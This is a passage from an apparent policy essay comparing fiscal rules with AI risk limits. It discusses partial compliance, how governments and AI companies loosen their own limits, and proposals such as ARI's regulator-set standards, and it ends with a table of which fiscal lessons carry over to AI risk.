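A compute share doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A developer could devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research and still build something far too dangerous to run. The scope of ARI's plan has a similar problem. It covers developers that use at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and spend at least $100 million a year on training. As training becomes more efficient, weaker hardware will produce equally capable models, so ARI would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

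The EU's 2024 reform suggests a way to combine detailed analysis with a rule that is easy to monitor. Every few years, the Commission and each government analyze the country's debt in detail and use the results to set a yearly path for spending, which officials then monitor. An AI regulator could similarly take risk estimates from assessors every few months and convert them into plain instructions, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety or a list of models that may be in use. Inspectors could check compliance every day. The conversion would be imprecise, and the reviews would have to be far more frequent than the EU's because AI changes much faster than a country's debt.

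### What happens when a limit starts to bind

*Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules* (Larch, Malzubris and Santacroce, 2023) compares EU countries' budgets with the EU's fiscal rules. On average, governments had met the limits only a little more than half the time since 1998. Countries differed widely, with Luxembourg complying in most years and France and Italy in far fewer.

A rule that governments break half the time can still be useful. In *National Numerical Fiscal Rules*, Reuter (2015) found that EU countries complied with the rules they had set for themselves only about half the time, but that their budgets still moved toward the limits after they adopted them. This is reasonably good for debt, because a government that borrows less in some years owes less at the end.

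Partial compliance with a risk limit also helps, but the remaining risk is much more serious than under a fiscal rule. In the AI Futures Project's example, the risk over 18 months is 75 percent at full speed and 42 percent if each of the three companies keeps to 1 percent a month. If they comply in half of the months and go at full speed in the others, the risk is about 62 percent, and higher if the breaches come near the end.

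Governments rewrite their limits as well as break them. France and Germany both had deficits above 3 percent from 2002, and in November 2003 the EU's finance ministers declined to take the next step against them. Each country could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. The European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' conclusions in 2004, and in 2005 the governments loosened the rules. In the United States, Congress replaced its expired budget rules with weaker ones, which it has repeatedly waived or, in Minarik's phrase, "cleverly manipulated". The European case is a warning about Elon Musk's suggestion, which Curi reports, that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models, because reviewers who expect to need leniency have a reason to offer it.

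AI companies can change their limits much more easily than governments can. Of the twelve company safety policies that existed in December 2025, all twelve included a way to update the policy, while only eight had conditions for halting the development of a model, as METR found. Several changes have come just as a limit was about to matter:

- **Anthropic, May 2025.** The company narrowed its next level of security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with privileged access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had lowered the bar at the last minute.
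- **OpenAI, April 2025.** The company stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The same revision added the company's exception for competitors' releases.

Anthropic's retreat in 2026 from its unilateral promise fits the same pattern, as does the revision that OpenAI announced a month before it classified Astra as "Critical".

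The timing doesn't prove bad faith. Companies learn most about a safety requirement when they first have to meet it, and sometimes they find it was badly written. Some revisions have also made policies stricter. Google DeepMind's third version covers harmful manipulation, a danger close to the one OpenAI had dropped. But Anthropic cited what rivals do to justify its 2026 change, and OpenAI did the same for its competitor clause. Those reasons would be just as persuasive if the original requirements had been right, so they are poor evidence that the requirements were wrong.

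ARI would take this decision away from the companies. The government would set minimum standards and update them on a fixed cycle, and no update could reduce the public's safety margin. The government could still relax technical requirements if safety research made them unnecessary. However, if a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the next update may make it compulsory, which could discourage some developers from demonstrating one, though others would be glad to see their rivals bear the same cost. The plan would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and Congress failed to renew its own budget rules.

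A more modest protection would be to let a company loosen its policy at any time, but apply the looser version only to models whose training began afterwards. Similarly, under American law, a change to congressional pay takes effect only after the next election. The delay would let companies fix a bad requirement while preventing them from rewriting it for a model that is about to fail it.

Governments can eventually loosen even strong fiscal rules. In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending from the debt brake and to allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund. But the amendment required a two-thirds majority in both chambers and followed a public debate, and everyone knew that the limit had changed. A company can usually loosen its AI risk budget by having its own board approve a new version of the policy.

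The table sorts these lessons together with the ones about correction, exceptions, punishment and investors.

| Fiscal lesson | What it depends on | Does it apply to AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Have someone independent make the estimates | The watchdog has access, secure funding and freedom to publish | Unchanged, though it cures bias better than ignorance |
| Monitor a simple limit that comes from a fuller assessment | The simple measure stays roughly in line with the danger between reviews | Unchanged, with much more frequent reviews |
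| Make it hard for those under a limit to loosen it | Somebody else has authority over the limit | Unchanged, and easier for a state to impose on companies than on itself |
| Keep a buffer | Shocks are of a known size, and there is time to rebuild | If the full buffer is in place before dangerous models arrive |
| Correct an overshoot | Slowing down reduces the danger | If the developer slows down and does the safety research before the breach |
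| Allow exceptions in emergencies | The borrower repays later | If the extra risk comes from a reserve saved beforehand |
| Penalise breaches | The punisher is still there and still stronger | If the state can refuse permission before a dangerous step |
| Loosen the limit until most will obey it | A little more borrowing does little harm | Fails for extinction risk |
| Check the final accounts | Borrowing leaves records | Fails, because a breach usually leaves no trace |
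| Let investors raise the alarm | Investors lose money before the borrower defaults | Fails for extinction, but partly works for smaller accidents |
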